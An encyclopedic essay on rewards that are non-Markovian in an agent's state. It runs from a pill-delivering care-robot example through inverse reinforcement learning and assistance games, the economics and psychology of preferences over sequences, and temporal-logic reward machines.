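# Human rewards that are non-Markovian in an agent's state representation

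## Why a person's goal may have no reward in the agent's state

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called the agent learns to act in the way that collects the most numerical reward over time. A designer writes the reward, or the agent infers it from a person's behaviour or ratings. Most of the theory assumes that the reward at each step depends only on the situation at that step and on what the agent does there. Such rewards are called Markov, after the mathematician Andrei Markov, who studied processes whose future depends on the past only through the present.

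People's goals often cannot be expressed as a reward on the agent's current state and action. Suppose a care robot must bring a patient one pill a day, but its state does not record whether the patient has already had the pill. The first delivery helps the patient and a second would harm them, but the robot is in the same state both times, so no single reward for delivering a pill can be correct. The patient's goal is therefore non-Markovian in the robot's state. This problem is most troublesome for systems that learn their goals from people, because the learning method will usually return a reward anyway, and that reward looks no different from a correct one.

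### States, histories and rewards

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), a reward function R, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. R may depend on the state alone, on the state and action, or on the state, action and next state. A policy π maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return.

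"Markov" here is a claim about what the state contains. Write the history up to time t as H_t = (S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, …, S_t). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the property as an equation:

P(S_{t+1}, R_{t+1} | H_t, A_t) = P(S_{t+1}, R_{t+1} | S_t, A_t)

In a Markovian state representation, once the current state and action are known, the rest of the history doesn't help predict the next state and reward. The same work gives the example of a robot whose state is not Markovian because it consists only of the current camera image. Two identical images can be taken at different velocities, and the same action then leads to different places.

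That robot's internal record of the world is much smaller than the world itself. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) distinguishes the two. A POMDP is a partially observable MDP, in which the agent receives observations but never the underlying state. The agent in the paper keeps an agent state Z_t and chooses its actions from Z_t alone. It updates this state by a fixed rule, Z_{t+1} = φ(Z_t, Y_{t+1}, A_t), where Y_{t+1} is the new observation and A_t is the action it took. The agent state could be a window of recent observations or the internal vector of a recurrent neural network.

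A Markov reward depends only on the current agent state, the action and sometimes the next agent state. A reward is non-Markovian if it differs between two histories that end in the same agent state and the same action. Whether a goal is non-Markovian therefore depends on how the agent represents its state. "One pill a day" is non-Markovian for the robot above, but it would be Markov if the robot's state included whether it had already given that day's pill.

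Sinha and Mahajan list two conditions under which an agent loses nothing by acting on its agent state. First, some function of the agent state and action gives the expected reward that the whole history would give. Second, the agent state is enough to predict its own next value. An agent state can meet the second condition without meeting the first. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2024) points out that an agent state that never changes predicts itself perfectly but may be useless for predicting reward. The pill robot is close to that case, so engineers who checked only how well it predicts its next state would find nothing wrong.

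### Where the formulas assume a shared state

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) runs the usual problem backwards: from observed behaviour it infers the reward that the behaviour serves. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the result out. A policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

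(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

P_a is the table of transition probabilities when the person always takes action a, and P_π is the corresponding table when the person follows π. The inverse matrix adds up discounted future visits to each state, so its product with R is the value of each state under π. The inequality means that switching to a for one step would not have been better in any state.

The assumption sits in the dimensions. With d states, R is a column of d numbers, one per state, and P_π has d rows because π picks one action per state. The person's values and the person's choices both live on the learner's list of states. Now let the learner watch a nurse who gives the pill in the morning and withholds it in the evening, and let the log contain only the robot's states. The log shows one state with two different actions in it, so there is no deterministic π to put into the theorem.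 A learner that allows random policies will see a coin-flipper, and flipping a coin is optimal only if the two actions are equally good. It will conclude that the nurse does not care whether the patient gets a pill. (Even with the right states, many rewards fit the same behaviour, but that is a separate difficulty.)

Arora and Doshi's definition of IRL explicitly assumes perfectly observed trajectories. In their description of the classical method, the learner starts with a completely observable state space. They also review work on incomplete perception, which they treat as an extension of the basic problem.

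Assistance games keep IRL's shared state but drop its assumption that the person acts as if no robot were there. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, R(s, a^H, a^R; θ). Here s is the state of the world, a^H and a^R are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ is a parameter for what the human wants. Both players observe s at every step, but only the human observes θ.

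Either player's policy may use the whole history of states and actions, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state, s, and the robot's belief about θ. This makes the game far easier to solve. Under these policies, the robot uses the past only to learn what the human wants, because s already contains everything else that affects reward. In their example about making paperclips and staples, s includes the stock of each item and the round number. For the care robot, someone would have to add information about the pill to s.

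Making the robot more uncertain about θ does not solve this problem. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) allows θ to be any assignment of numbers to states, so its assistance game covers every possible reward on the current state. However uncertain the robot in that game is about the patient's wishes, its hypotheses will not include "one pill a day" unless the state distinguishes a first pill from a second. More recent work keeps the same form. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the robot chooses its action based on the shared state, its belief about the objective and the human's latest action.

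The blog post *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* gives another example of this limit. Its robot can manipulate the human with its first move, for instance with drugs or propaganda, and the human then pursues one reward if manipulated and another if not. The post argues that a compound of the two is not a legal reward in the game, because it depends on an earlier action and the game's reward depends only on the latest state and actions. The definition could be widened to allow rewards on whole histories, but the post finds that this creates other problems, including that the compound misdescribes what the human knows about their own values.

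Formally, the shared state s does reflect a delivery, because s stands for the world, and the world includes a pill bottle with one fewer pill in it afterward. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) build on this in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. They note that earlier analysis assumed full observation by both parties, and they study games in which the human and the assistant each get only partial observations, while the reward remains a function of the world state. But a working robot has no access to s. Its engineers substitute whatever its sensors and memory supply, and the guarantees proved for s do not carry over to that substitute.

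Treating the entire history as the state makes any reward on histories Markov. But then no state recurs within a run, so what the agent learns in one state doesn't help it in another unless something else links the two. Useful fixes keep less of the history, typically by running a small automaton alongside the original state.

### Forgotten events, unseen events and valued sequences

How much a repair can achieve depends on why the reward is missing from the agent state.

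Sometimes the agent observed the event that the reward depends on but did not keep it in its state. The robot's camera registered the pill going into the patient's hand, and the next update of the agent state discarded that fact. Memory fixes this problem completely. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) gives the general form, in which the reward R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}) depends on a hidden state h as well as on the visible state and action, and h evolves by h_{t+1} = δ(h_t, s_t, a_t). In one of the paper's test tasks, an agent moves about a square and its state is its position. A treasure zone gives a reward of 1 per step only if the agent has already passed through a key zone, so h is a single bit that starts at 0 and turns to 1 in the key zone. The reward is Markov again if the state includes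 both h and the position. The agent can compute h from the states and actions it has observed, though it may first have to learn δ.

The problem is worse when the reward depends on an event the agent never observed. Suppose a night nurse sometimes gives the pill while the robot is charging in the corridor. The robot can then have identical histories on two mornings, even though the patient has had the pill on only one of them. The reward is therefore not a function of the robot's history, and the robot could not determine it even with perfect recall.

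The robot can work with the expected reward given its history. The usual tool is the belief state, which *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) defines as the probability of each hidden state given the history so far, updated by Bayes' rule after each action and observation. If a first pill is worth +1 and a second −10, and q is the robot's probability that the nurse has already been, then delivering has an expected reward of (1 − q) − 10q = 1 − 11q, and the robot should deliver only if q is below 1/11. At q = 1/2 it should stay away and score 0, whereas a robot that could ask the patient and trust the answer would average 1/2. Memory still helps somewhat, since an empty blister pack seen an hour ago should raise q, but to reach that average the robot needs a sensor or an answer from the patient. Sinha and Mahajan note that computing a belief state requires a correct model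 of the environment, which an agent that learns by trial and error does not start with.

The person may not have seen the event either. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks a world with a genocide happening out of view equal to one without it, although they would much prefer the world without it. Such ratings measure what the person could see, so a better memory would help the agent reproduce the ratings but would not bring it closer to what the person cares about. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans make the related statistical point that machine learning is good at predicting observed signals but much less useful for finding the correct values of a model's unobserved variables.

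In other cases the agent has observed everything, but the person values the order or shape of the sequence, which no single moment contains. The patient wants the pill after breakfast, or prefers a day on which the pain eases to one with the same pains in the opposite order. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) starts from this idea and attaches preferences to full histories, of which the physical state is only a part. One can then compare the same future plan after a traumatic past and after an elating one, and the person may rank it differently even though the physical present is identical.

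Memory can also fix this if it keeps the right summary of earlier events. For "after breakfast", one bit is enough, and for easing pain, the previous reading may be enough. The problem is harder when the summary is part of the person's psychology. Early and colleagues allow this summary, h, to be something like a mood that earlier events have shifted, and the agent then has to learn from the person's responses how the mood changes. They also note that dependence on earlier events may come from bias in how people judge sequences, or may reflect sound reasons that the state omits. A memory can represent either, and a good fit to the ratings isn't enough to tell which.

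### One pill, two look-alike visits

The forgotten pill is the simplest of these cases, and it shows what goes wrong when an agent fits a Markov reward anyway. The robot visits the patient twice a day. Its agent state includes no clock and no record of the pill, so it is the same on both visits. The first pill of the day scores +1, a second scores −10, and a visit without a pill scores 0. The robot averages the scores it receives to get a reward for delivering.

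Suppose that the data come from a policy that delivers with probability p at each visit. Half of all deliveries then happen on the second visit, and on a fraction p of those the patient has already had a pill. The mean reward per delivery is

(1 − p/2) × 1 + (p/2) × (−10) = 1 − 5.5p

The patient's wishes are fixed throughout, and yet the fitted reward changes sign at p = 2/11, or about 0.18.

| Source of the data | Fitted reward per delivery | What an agent maximising it does | True score per day |
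|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers with probability 0.1 | +0.45 | Delivers twice | −9 |
| Delivers with probability 0.5 | −1.75 | Never delivers | 0 |
| Delivers with probability 1 | −4.5 | Never delivers | 0 |
| Nurse who gives exactly one pill a day | +1 | Delivers twice | −9 |

The last row shows the worst case. The nurse acts perfectly and every delivery in the log received full marks, yet the robot that learns from the log overdoses the patient every day. At p = 0.1, the policy that generated the data benefited the patient slightly, by 0.09 a day, but optimising the reward fitted to that data harms the patient by 9.

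No other constant reward for delivering would have helped. If each delivery is worth c, the total is c times the number of deliveries, so the best plan is to always deliver if c is positive and never deliver if c is negative. But the best memoryless policy delivers with probability 1/11, because delivering with probability p scores 2p − 11p² a day on average, which peaks at p = 1/11 with a score of 1/11. That policy is optimal only if c = 0, and then every policy is optimal. An MDP always has an optimal policy that does not randomise, so a benefit from randomising is a sign that the state is missing information. Sinha and Mahajan show the same effect in a three-state problem with no observations and γ = 0.9, where the best memoryless policy picks one of two actions with probability about 0.39.

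The goal can be written as a reward if the robot's state includes one more bit, which turns to 1 when the robot delivers a pill and returns to 0 at midnight. Delivering is then worth +1 when the bit is 0 and −10 when it is 1, whatever policy produced the data, as long as the data contain both cases. With this reward, the robot delivers one pill a day and scores 1 each day.

A robot with a clock can instead deliver only in the morning, which also scores 1. Sinha and colleagues develop this idea into an algorithm for learning policies that repeat on a fixed cycle. In one of their examples, the best fixed rule on the current observation scores 4.02, the best nine-step cycle scores 9.61, and full use of the history scores 10. In the pill example, the clock makes the right policy available but doesn't correct the fitted reward. The mean reward for an evening delivery is 1 − 11p, where p is now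 the chance that the patient had a pill that morning. If p = 0.05 in the data, the mean is +0.45, so the robot delivers in the evening too.

Behind these numbers is a general formula. Sinha and colleagues prove that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, settles under suitable conditions on the solution of an MDP whose rewards are averages. For a policy without a cycle the averages are

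r_μ(z, a) = Σ_s r(s, a) ζ_μ(s | z)

where μ is the policy that gathered the data and ζ_μ(s | z) is the long-run share of the time in agent state z that the world spends in state s. If z settles what r(s, a) is, the weights make no difference. If z lumps together situations that the person would tell apart, the weights are part of the answer, and they belong to μ. More data from the same source only estimates the same average more precisely.

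Refitting the reward to the robot's own behavior doesn't help either. Starting from data at p = 0.1, the robot learns a reward of +0.45 and delivers at every visit. Its new records have p = 1, and refitting to them gives a reward of −4.5, so it stops delivering. After that, its records contain no deliveries that could correct that reward.

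## How people judge sequences of events: economics and psychology from 1960 to 2026

The pill robot goes wrong because it scores each visit separately and adds up the scores. Economists have long used the same kind of sum to describe people, and experiments have shown in some detail where people depart from it.

### Discounted utility

The economist Paul Samuelson proposed the discounted-utility model in 1937. For a person who consumes c_t, …, c_T over time, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, write it as

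U_t = Σ_{k=0}^{T−t} D(k) u(c_{t+k}), where D(k) = (1/(1 + ρ))^k

Here u(c) is the well-being from a period's consumption, and ρ is the rate at which the person discounts the future. The formula gives the return of an MDP with reward u and discount factor 1/(1 + ρ).

Frederick and colleagues find two assumptions of independence in the formula. The first, consumption independence, is that well-being in one period does not depend on consumption in any other. In their example, this means that whether a person ate Italian food last night should not affect their choice between an Italian and a Thai restaurant tonight. The second, utility independence, is that the value of a sequence is the discounted sum of the well-being in each period. This rules out preferring a steady life to one with sharp ups and downs if both have the same discounted total.

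Economists adopted the model almost at once, and it gained further support in 1960, when Tjalling Koopmans derived it from axioms. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, he showed that simple postulates about the utility of an infinite consumption programme imply impatience, at least for broad classes of programmes. The additive form also needs an axiom of independence, under which an outcome that two sequences share in the same period cannot affect which of them the person prefers.

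Neither Koopmans nor Samuelson thought independence was realistic. In the passages that Frederick and colleagues quote, Koopmans wrote that "one cannot claim a high degree of realism" for it, because goods may complement each other across periods. Samuelson wrote that the wine he drank yesterday affects how he would trade wine for milk today. An agent whose state contains only tonight's menu has the same problem as the pill robot, because no fixed value for Thai food will match the preferences of a diner who likes variety.

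### A stock of past consumption

Economists repaired the first assumption by adding a memory. In habit-formation models, which James Duesenberry suggested in 1952 and others formalised in the 1970s, well-being depends on current consumption and on a stock z that summarises earlier consumption. Frederick and colleagues give the usual form, u(c_τ; z_τ), with

z_τ = Σ_{i≥1} λ^i c_{τ−i}

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the effect of past consumption fades. In these models, a larger stock also makes an extra unit of consumption more valuable now, as with an addictive drug.

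The sum runs over the whole past, but nobody has to store the whole past to compute it. Separating out the latest term gives

z_{τ+1} = λ(z_τ + c_τ)

The next stock therefore depends only on the current stock and current consumption. Adding this one number, z, to the state makes the reward Markov again, just as one extra bit did for the pill robot.

Suppose that λ = ½, that the stock starts at 2, and that the person compares each year's pay with the stock, counting +1 for each unit above it and −2 for each unit below. Pay of 1, 2, 3 then scores −2 + 0.5 + 1.25 = −0.25, while pay of 3, 2, 1 scores 1 − 1 − 2.5 = −2.5. This person prefers the rising sequence, though discounted utility with any positive ρ would favour the falling one. Frederick and colleagues point out that habits can also produce a preference for falling consumption, depending on the initial stock and on whether consuming now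 raises or lowers later well-being.

Models of habit formation violate consumption independence but satisfy utility independence. The total is still a sum of well-being at separate moments. Past consumption matters only through its effect on well-being at those moments, which is why such a small memory is enough.

### Dinners in the right order

Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, tested whether people's choices fit any weighted sum over periods. They asked 95 Harvard undergraduates to choose between a free dinner at a fancy French restaurant and one at a local Greek restaurant, and 86% preferred the French dinner. Of these, 80% wanted it in one month rather than two. But when choosing the order of a French and a Greek dinner, one in each month, 57% put the French dinner second. No single set of weights fits both results, because wanting the French dinner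 sooner implies that the earlier month has more weight, while putting it second implies that the later month does.

The preference for improvement also depended on how close together the events were. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 48 museum visitors to schedule one weekend with an irritating aunt and another with friends. When the weekends were consecutive, 90% chose to see the aunt first, compared with 52% when they were six months apart. People seem to care about order mainly when they see the events as one sequence.

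In another experiment, Loewenstein and Prelec tested independence directly. They asked 51 museum visitors to choose between two plans for five Saturday nights, and 88% preferred a French dinner on the third Saturday to one on the first, with the other nights at home. They then added a lobster dinner on the fifth Saturday to both plans. Under independence, this shared addition should not change anyone's preference. But 51% now preferred the French dinner on the first Saturday, so at least 39% of the visitors must have switched.

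To explain this, Loewenstein and Prelec propose that people like sequences that improve and also like good events to be spread out. For n periods with utilities u₁, …, u_n, they define

d_t = (t/n) Σ_{i=1}^{n} u_i − Σ_{i=1}^{t} u_i

Value = Σ u_t + β Σ d_t + σ Σ |d_t|

The quantity d_t is the gap between what the person would have received by period t if the total were spread evenly and what they have received by then. A positive β means the person likes improvement, and a negative σ means they like an even spread.

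In one example, a person plans dinners for three weekends. A dinner at home has a value of 0, a French dinner 1 and a lobster dinner 2, with β = 0.2 and σ = −0.3. If the third dinner is at home, the sequence (1, 0, 0) is worth 0.5 and (0, 1, 0) is worth 0.8, so the person has the French dinner on the second weekend. If the third dinner is lobster, (1, 0, 2) is worth 2.9 and (0, 1, 2) is worth 2.8, so the person has the French dinner on the first weekend.

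The two motives require very different amounts of memory from an agent. If σ is zero, the formula reduces to a sum in which period t has the weight 1 + β(t − (n + 1)/2). An agent that knows the date and the length of the sequence can apply those weights with no record of earlier events. The spreading term does require a record, because it compares each running total with a share of the final total, which is unknown until the sequence ends. An agent that scores the sequence as it unfolds may have to keep every running total, so the memory it needs can grow with the length of the sequence.

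Predicting how a person judges a sequence also requires knowing which stretch of time they have in mind. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 101 museum visitors when they would use two coupons for fancy dinners. Visitors with no deadline scheduled the second dinner a median of 8 weeks away. Those who had to use the coupons within two years scheduled it a median of 26 weeks away, even though a deadline only removes options. The deadline probably gave them a longer period over which to spread the dinners.

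### The better ending

People in the dinner experiments planned ahead, but Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked people to choose between two experiences they had already had. Thirty-two male students each went through two trials, in an order that varied between students. In the short trial, the student held one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which most still found unpleasant.

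The students then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the long one. On a discomfort scale from 0 to 14, their average reading was 8.34 after the first 60 seconds of the long trial and dropped by 2.65 during the extra 30 seconds. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by two points or more, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11. When Kahneman and colleagues repeated the experiment without the continuous ratings, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

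These choices fit the peak-end rule, under which people judge an episode roughly by the average of its worst and last moments. In an earlier study that Kahneman and colleagues describe, subjects read another person's discomfort ratings, taken every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it is the same series with five more minutes of discomfort at the end. The average of peak and end is 6 for the longer series and 8 for the shorter one.

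The rule has held up well since then. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well*, a meta-analysis by Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), found a large peak-end effect that was robust across the conditions examined. The effect was stronger than those of an episode's duration, beginning or overall trend.

To reproduce such judgements, an agent needs to remember only the worst reading so far and the latest one. A reward model fitted to people's ratings could learn to keep both. But an agent that maximised those ratings would have a reason to prolong a painful procedure if the extra pain was milder. In the example above, five more minutes of discomfort improve the score by two points.

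### Values or mistakes

Whether an agent should copy these judgements depends on whether they express what people value. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) argue that adding moments of misery should make an experience worse, and that this rule has the force of a logical principle. The students' choice violated the rule, and Kahneman and colleagues call it a mistake. On average, the students rated the long trial as causing less discomfort overall, which was false because it contained all the pain of the short trial and more. None of them mentioned any advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile.

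Frederick and colleagues defend many of the other departures from discounted utility, and people who learn that their choices violate the model usually don't think they have made a mistake. In one study they describe, respondents preferred a salary that rose from $23,000 to $27,000 over one that fell from $27,000 to $23,000. They still preferred the rising salary after the researchers explained that, with suitable saving, the falling one would let them consume more every year. The respondents may have doubted their ability to save, or disliked what a falling salary suggests about a career, and both are reasonable grounds for caring about order.

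Faulty memory is a good explanation of the cold-water choices, but it can't explain the dinner choices, because those respondents had both plans in front of them and nothing to remember. It also can't explain choices about hypothetical headaches. In a study that Frederick and colleagues report, between 82% and 92% of subjects preferred pain that lessened over time to pain that grew, with the total held equal, whether the sequence lasted an hour or twenty years. A patient who wants pain to ease during the day probably cares about the order, but the case for adding pain to improve the ending is much weaker.

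Another experiment would help separate the two readings of the cold-water result. The experimenter could offer the student a dry towel after 60 seconds. A student who values a gentle ending should refuse it and keep his hand in the water. Kahneman and colleagues expect students would take the towel, but they did not offer one.

Even so, Kahneman and colleagues do not claim that doctors should decide by the sum of momentary pain alone. Few patients would agree in advance to extra pain for the sake of a better memory, yet patients who had been through both versions of a procedure would generally choose to repeat the longer one. The researchers doubt there is a simple answer to which preference should count.

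### Whole lives

In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), the philosopher J. David Velleman denies that a life's value is the sum of its momentary well-being, even for people who remember everything correctly. He compares a life that begins in deprivation and rises to success with one that begins in bliss and declines into misery. He argues that most of us would think the first life better, even if both contained the same total of momentary well-being.

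Velleman attributes this to how the events of a life bear on one another, and not to the upward slope alone. One person has ten bad years of marriage, divorces, and is then happy with someone else. Another has ten equally bad years, but the couple learn from them and become equally happy together. Velleman considers the second life better, although every year feels as good or bad as its counterpart in the first, because the bad years helped the couple become happy instead of being wasted. In his view, later events can change what the bad years contribute to the life without changing how they felt.

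Someone who thinks a life's value is the sum of its moments can reply that the moments are not really equal. People enjoy seeing their lives improve, and a couple who came through a bad decade may take satisfaction in having done so. We may fail to imagine the lives without those extra pleasures, and our judgement may still reflect them. The peak-end results support a related reply about the first pair of lives, that we give the ending too much weight. They do little to explain away the marriage example, because its endings are equally happy.

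If Velleman is right, the agent has to remember both a running stock of well-being and which earlier troubles a later event could redeem.

### The smallest sufficient memory

In these examples, someone chose a memory and then checked whether it fitted. William Haskell's *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (July 2026) instead derives the memory from the person's preferences. The model has finitely many periods and physical states. A history lists the states and consumption so far, and the person ranks pairs of a history and a plan for the remaining periods.

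Haskell merges two histories of the same length if they meet three conditions:

- They end in the same physical state.
- The person is indifferent between them under every plan that could follow.
- If the same consumption and the same next state extend both of them, the two longer histories also merge.

Each group of merged histories becomes one state of the new model. The last condition ensures that the agent can work out its next group from its current group, the latest consumption and the next physical state, without the full history.

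The aim is to compute the utility of a plan recursively, from current consumption and the utilities of what may come next, starting at the final period and working backwards. Haskell proves that the merged histories are the coarsest memory that supports this. Any other memory that supports it for the same utilities must make at least the same distinctions among the histories that can occur.

The result needs six axioms and a technical condition on how the person values risk. Two standard axioms require the ranking to be complete and transitive and to have no sudden jumps. A third ties the ranking in the last period to a given final value. A fourth requires extra consumption now to be strictly better if future utility stays the same, and a fifth requires that the person's ranking of uncertain future utilities not depend on how much they consume today.

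The remaining axiom, dynamic consistency, is the hardest to reconcile with the experiments. It applies to two plans with the same consumption today. If the person will find the rest of the first plan at least as good as the rest of the second tomorrow, whatever state occurs, they must find the first plan at least as good today.

A student breaks this axiom if he picks the long trial beforehand but would take the towel after 60 seconds. Both trials begin with the same 60 seconds, so he ranks the endings one way in advance and the other way when he gets there. Someone who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but will take the $100 when the thirtieth day comes, also breaks it. Frederick and colleagues report many experiments in which people prefer the earlier reward only when it is close. Such a person has no single ranking for the construction to start from, so someone must first decide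 which of the conflicting preferences counts.

The pill example shows how the merging works. The robot makes two visits a day and, as before, scores +1 for a first pill and −10 for a second. Let the utility of a plan be the sum of the scores still to come. Before the evening visit on the seventh day, the robot has made 13 visits and could have delivered or withheld a pill at each, so there are 2¹³ = 8,192 possible histories. Delivering a pill that evening scores −10 if the robot delivered one that morning and +1 otherwise, so histories that differ on the morning pill cannot merge. Nothing from earlier days affects future scores, so histories that agree on the morning pill do merge, which leaves two groups. Before a morning visit, all histories merge into one group. The groups therefore supply the bit that the robot was missing, which records whether it has already delivered a pill that day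 and resets at midnight.

However, the example does not quite satisfy the axioms. Haskell treats consumption as a continuous quantity and assumes that more of it is better, other things equal, but a second pill is worse. One way around this is to count the second pill as an immediate benefit of +1 followed by a harm of −11 the next morning. The total is still −10, but the robot must now remember overnight whether it gave an overdose, so there are two groups before a morning visit as well. The size of the smallest memory therefore depends on when the harm is counted. If the dose were continuous, the robot would also have to remember an amount instead of a bit.

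We may also know which past events matter without knowing why they matter. In one of Haskell's examples, a person's memory of recent disasters serves as their estimate of the probability of another disaster and also distresses them directly. Their behaviour may then reflect pessimism, distress or both. Similarly, a patient who refuses a pill after a bad reaction may expect another reaction, or may have come to hate the pill.

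## Temporal-logic rewards compiled into a larger state, 1996 to 2018

Haskell's construction starts from a person's complete ranking of histories and plans, which nobody has written down. Researchers in automated planning started instead from a rule that someone can state, such as rewarding a robot for bringing coffee soon after a request. In 1996, Fahiem Bacchus, Craig Boutilier and Adam Grove showed how to write such rules as logical formulas about the past. They also gave an algorithm that works out from the formulas what the agent has to remember and adds it to the state.

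This work starts from the decision process with non-Markovian rewards (NMRDP), an MDP whose reward depends on the whole sequence of states so far, R(s₀, s₁, …, s_t). A table cannot list such a function because the number of possible sequences has no limit, but a short formula can pick out infinitely many of them.

### Formulas about the past

The transitions of an NMRDP are still Markov, so the pill robot now needs a clock. Let its state be midnight, morning or evening, always in that order, with a visit in the morning and another in the evening. The state still doesn't record the pill, and the scores are as before: +1 for the day's first pill and −10 for a second. (This is close to an example in the literature. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, an article first published in 2006, describe a care robot that should make sure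 a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours.)

The formulas refer to events through labels. Here n is true at midnight, and p is true when the robot gives a pill. Past linear temporal logic combines labels using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and two operators about time:

- ⊖f, or "previously f", is true if f was true one step earlier. It is always false at the first step.
- f S g, or "f since g", is true if g was true at some step and f has been true at every step after it, up to now.

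So ¬p S n means that there has been no pill since midnight. A reward function is a list of formulas with a number attached to each, and at every step the agent receives the sum of the numbers whose formulas are true. The pill rule needs two entries:

p ∧ ⊖(¬p S n) : +1

p ∧ ¬⊖(¬p S n) : −10

The "previously" is there because giving a pill makes ¬p S n false at once. What matters is whether it was true just before.

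| Step | Labels | ¬p S n | ⊖(¬p S n) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight | n | true | false | 0 |
| Morning, pill | p | false | true | +1 |
| Evening, pill | p | false | false | −10 |
| Midnight | n | true | false | 0 |
| Morning, no pill | none | true | true | 0 |
| Evening, pill | p | false | true | +1 |

The evening pill scores −10 on the first day and +1 on the second, although the clock and the action are the same.

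### Working out what to remember

Checking these formulas seems to require the whole history. The translations of past formulas avoid this with an identity:

f S g = g ∨ (f ∧ ⊖(f S g))

It splits "since" into a part about the present and a part about the previous step. The algorithm uses it to ask, for each formula, what must have been true one step earlier for the formula to be true now. This operation is called regression. For the pill rule it goes as follows:

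1. Take the +1 formula at a visit where the robot gives a pill. It is true if ¬p S n was true one step earlier, so the agent must keep track of ¬p S n. At a visit without a pill, the +1 formula is false whatever happened before.
2. Now do the same for ¬p S n. At midnight it is true whatever happened before. When the robot gives a pill, it is false whatever happened before. At any other step it keeps its previous value.
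3. The −10 formula leads back to ¬p S n as well. No new formulas appear, so one bit of memory is enough.

The 1996 work has two versions of the translation, which Thiébaux and colleagues describe in detail. The simple version makes a separate copy of a state for every combination of subformulas that can be true there. For the pill rule, it makes two copies of midnight because the value of the subformula ⊖(¬p S n) at midnight depends on whether the patient had a pill the day before, even though no later reward depends on that. The second version first runs regression through all the states to find which subformulas can still affect a reward from each one. It makes copies only for those, so it keeps a single midnight.

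Both versions list every state, which is a serious drawback when true-or-false variables describe the world, because each extra variable doubles the number of states. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1997), in *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, instead left the states unlisted and added a few variables to the description. Each new variable stands for a formula that begins with "previously". The pill rule needs only one, t, for ⊖(¬p S n), and its next value is

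t′ = n ∨ (¬p ∧ t)

A pill then scores +1 if t is true and −10 if it is false. In general, the added variables must determine whether each reward formula is true, and the current values of the added and ordinary variables must together determine the added variables' next values. Sinha and Mahajan put much the same conditions on an agent state. The number of new variables is at most the number of temporal operators in the formulas.

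### Formulas about the future

Thiébaux and colleagues wrote their formulas about the future instead, using a special symbol, $, for "the agent receives the reward now". Their pattern for rewarding the first response to each command gives the positive half of the pill rule:

□(n → ○(¬p U (p ∧ $)))

Here □ means "always", ○ means "at the next step", and f U g means that f stays true until g is true, or forever if g never is. So the first pill after each midnight, if there is one, comes with a reward.

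At each step, the method rewrites the formula into one that must hold from the next step on. After midnight, the part ¬p U (p ∧ $) is pending. A visit without a pill leaves it pending. At a visit with a pill, the formula would become false unless the agent received the reward, so the agent receives it and the pending part disappears. A second formula, worth −10, can handle extra pills in the same way. The rewritten formulas are the agent's memory, and after the first midnight they take only two forms.

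This suits planning programs that search forward from a starting state and never build most of the others, because the rewriting happens only along the histories that the program explores. It also lets a designer write formulas that make no sense as rewards. For example, ○p → $ gives a reward now if a pill is coming at the next step, which the agent cannot yet know. Formulas about the past rule out this mistake. For formulas about the future, Thiébaux and colleagues can offer only restrictions on how to write them and an error message when one becomes impossible to satisfy.

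### Automata and the product MDP

Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018), in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, replaced both of these purpose-built methods with standard tools from the theory of automata. The history at any step is finite, so they use logics over finite sequences, which differ from the more familiar temporal logics over unending runs. One is LTLf, a version of linear temporal logic. The other, LDLf, adds regular expressions, which are patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition. In LDLf, the condition for a first pill is

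⟨true*; n; (¬p)*; p⟩end

This means any number of steps, then midnight, then any number of steps without a pill, then a pill, and the history so far ends there.

LTLf and the past logic can express exactly the same patterns. Unlike LDLf, neither can express a reward due after every second pill, although an automaton needs only two nodes to track it. Brafman and colleagues give the example of a physician who should check a patient, update the record, repeat this any number of times and then upload the records. In LDLf the whole routine is ((check; update)*; upload)*, while their LTLf version takes five separate conditions.

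An algorithm turns each formula into an automaton, a finite machine that reads the labels one step at a time. For the pill rule, two nodes are enough:

- In the node "due", there has been no pill since midnight. Reading p pays +1 and moves to "done".
- In the node "done", reading p pays −10 and the automaton stays there. Reading n moves it to "due".

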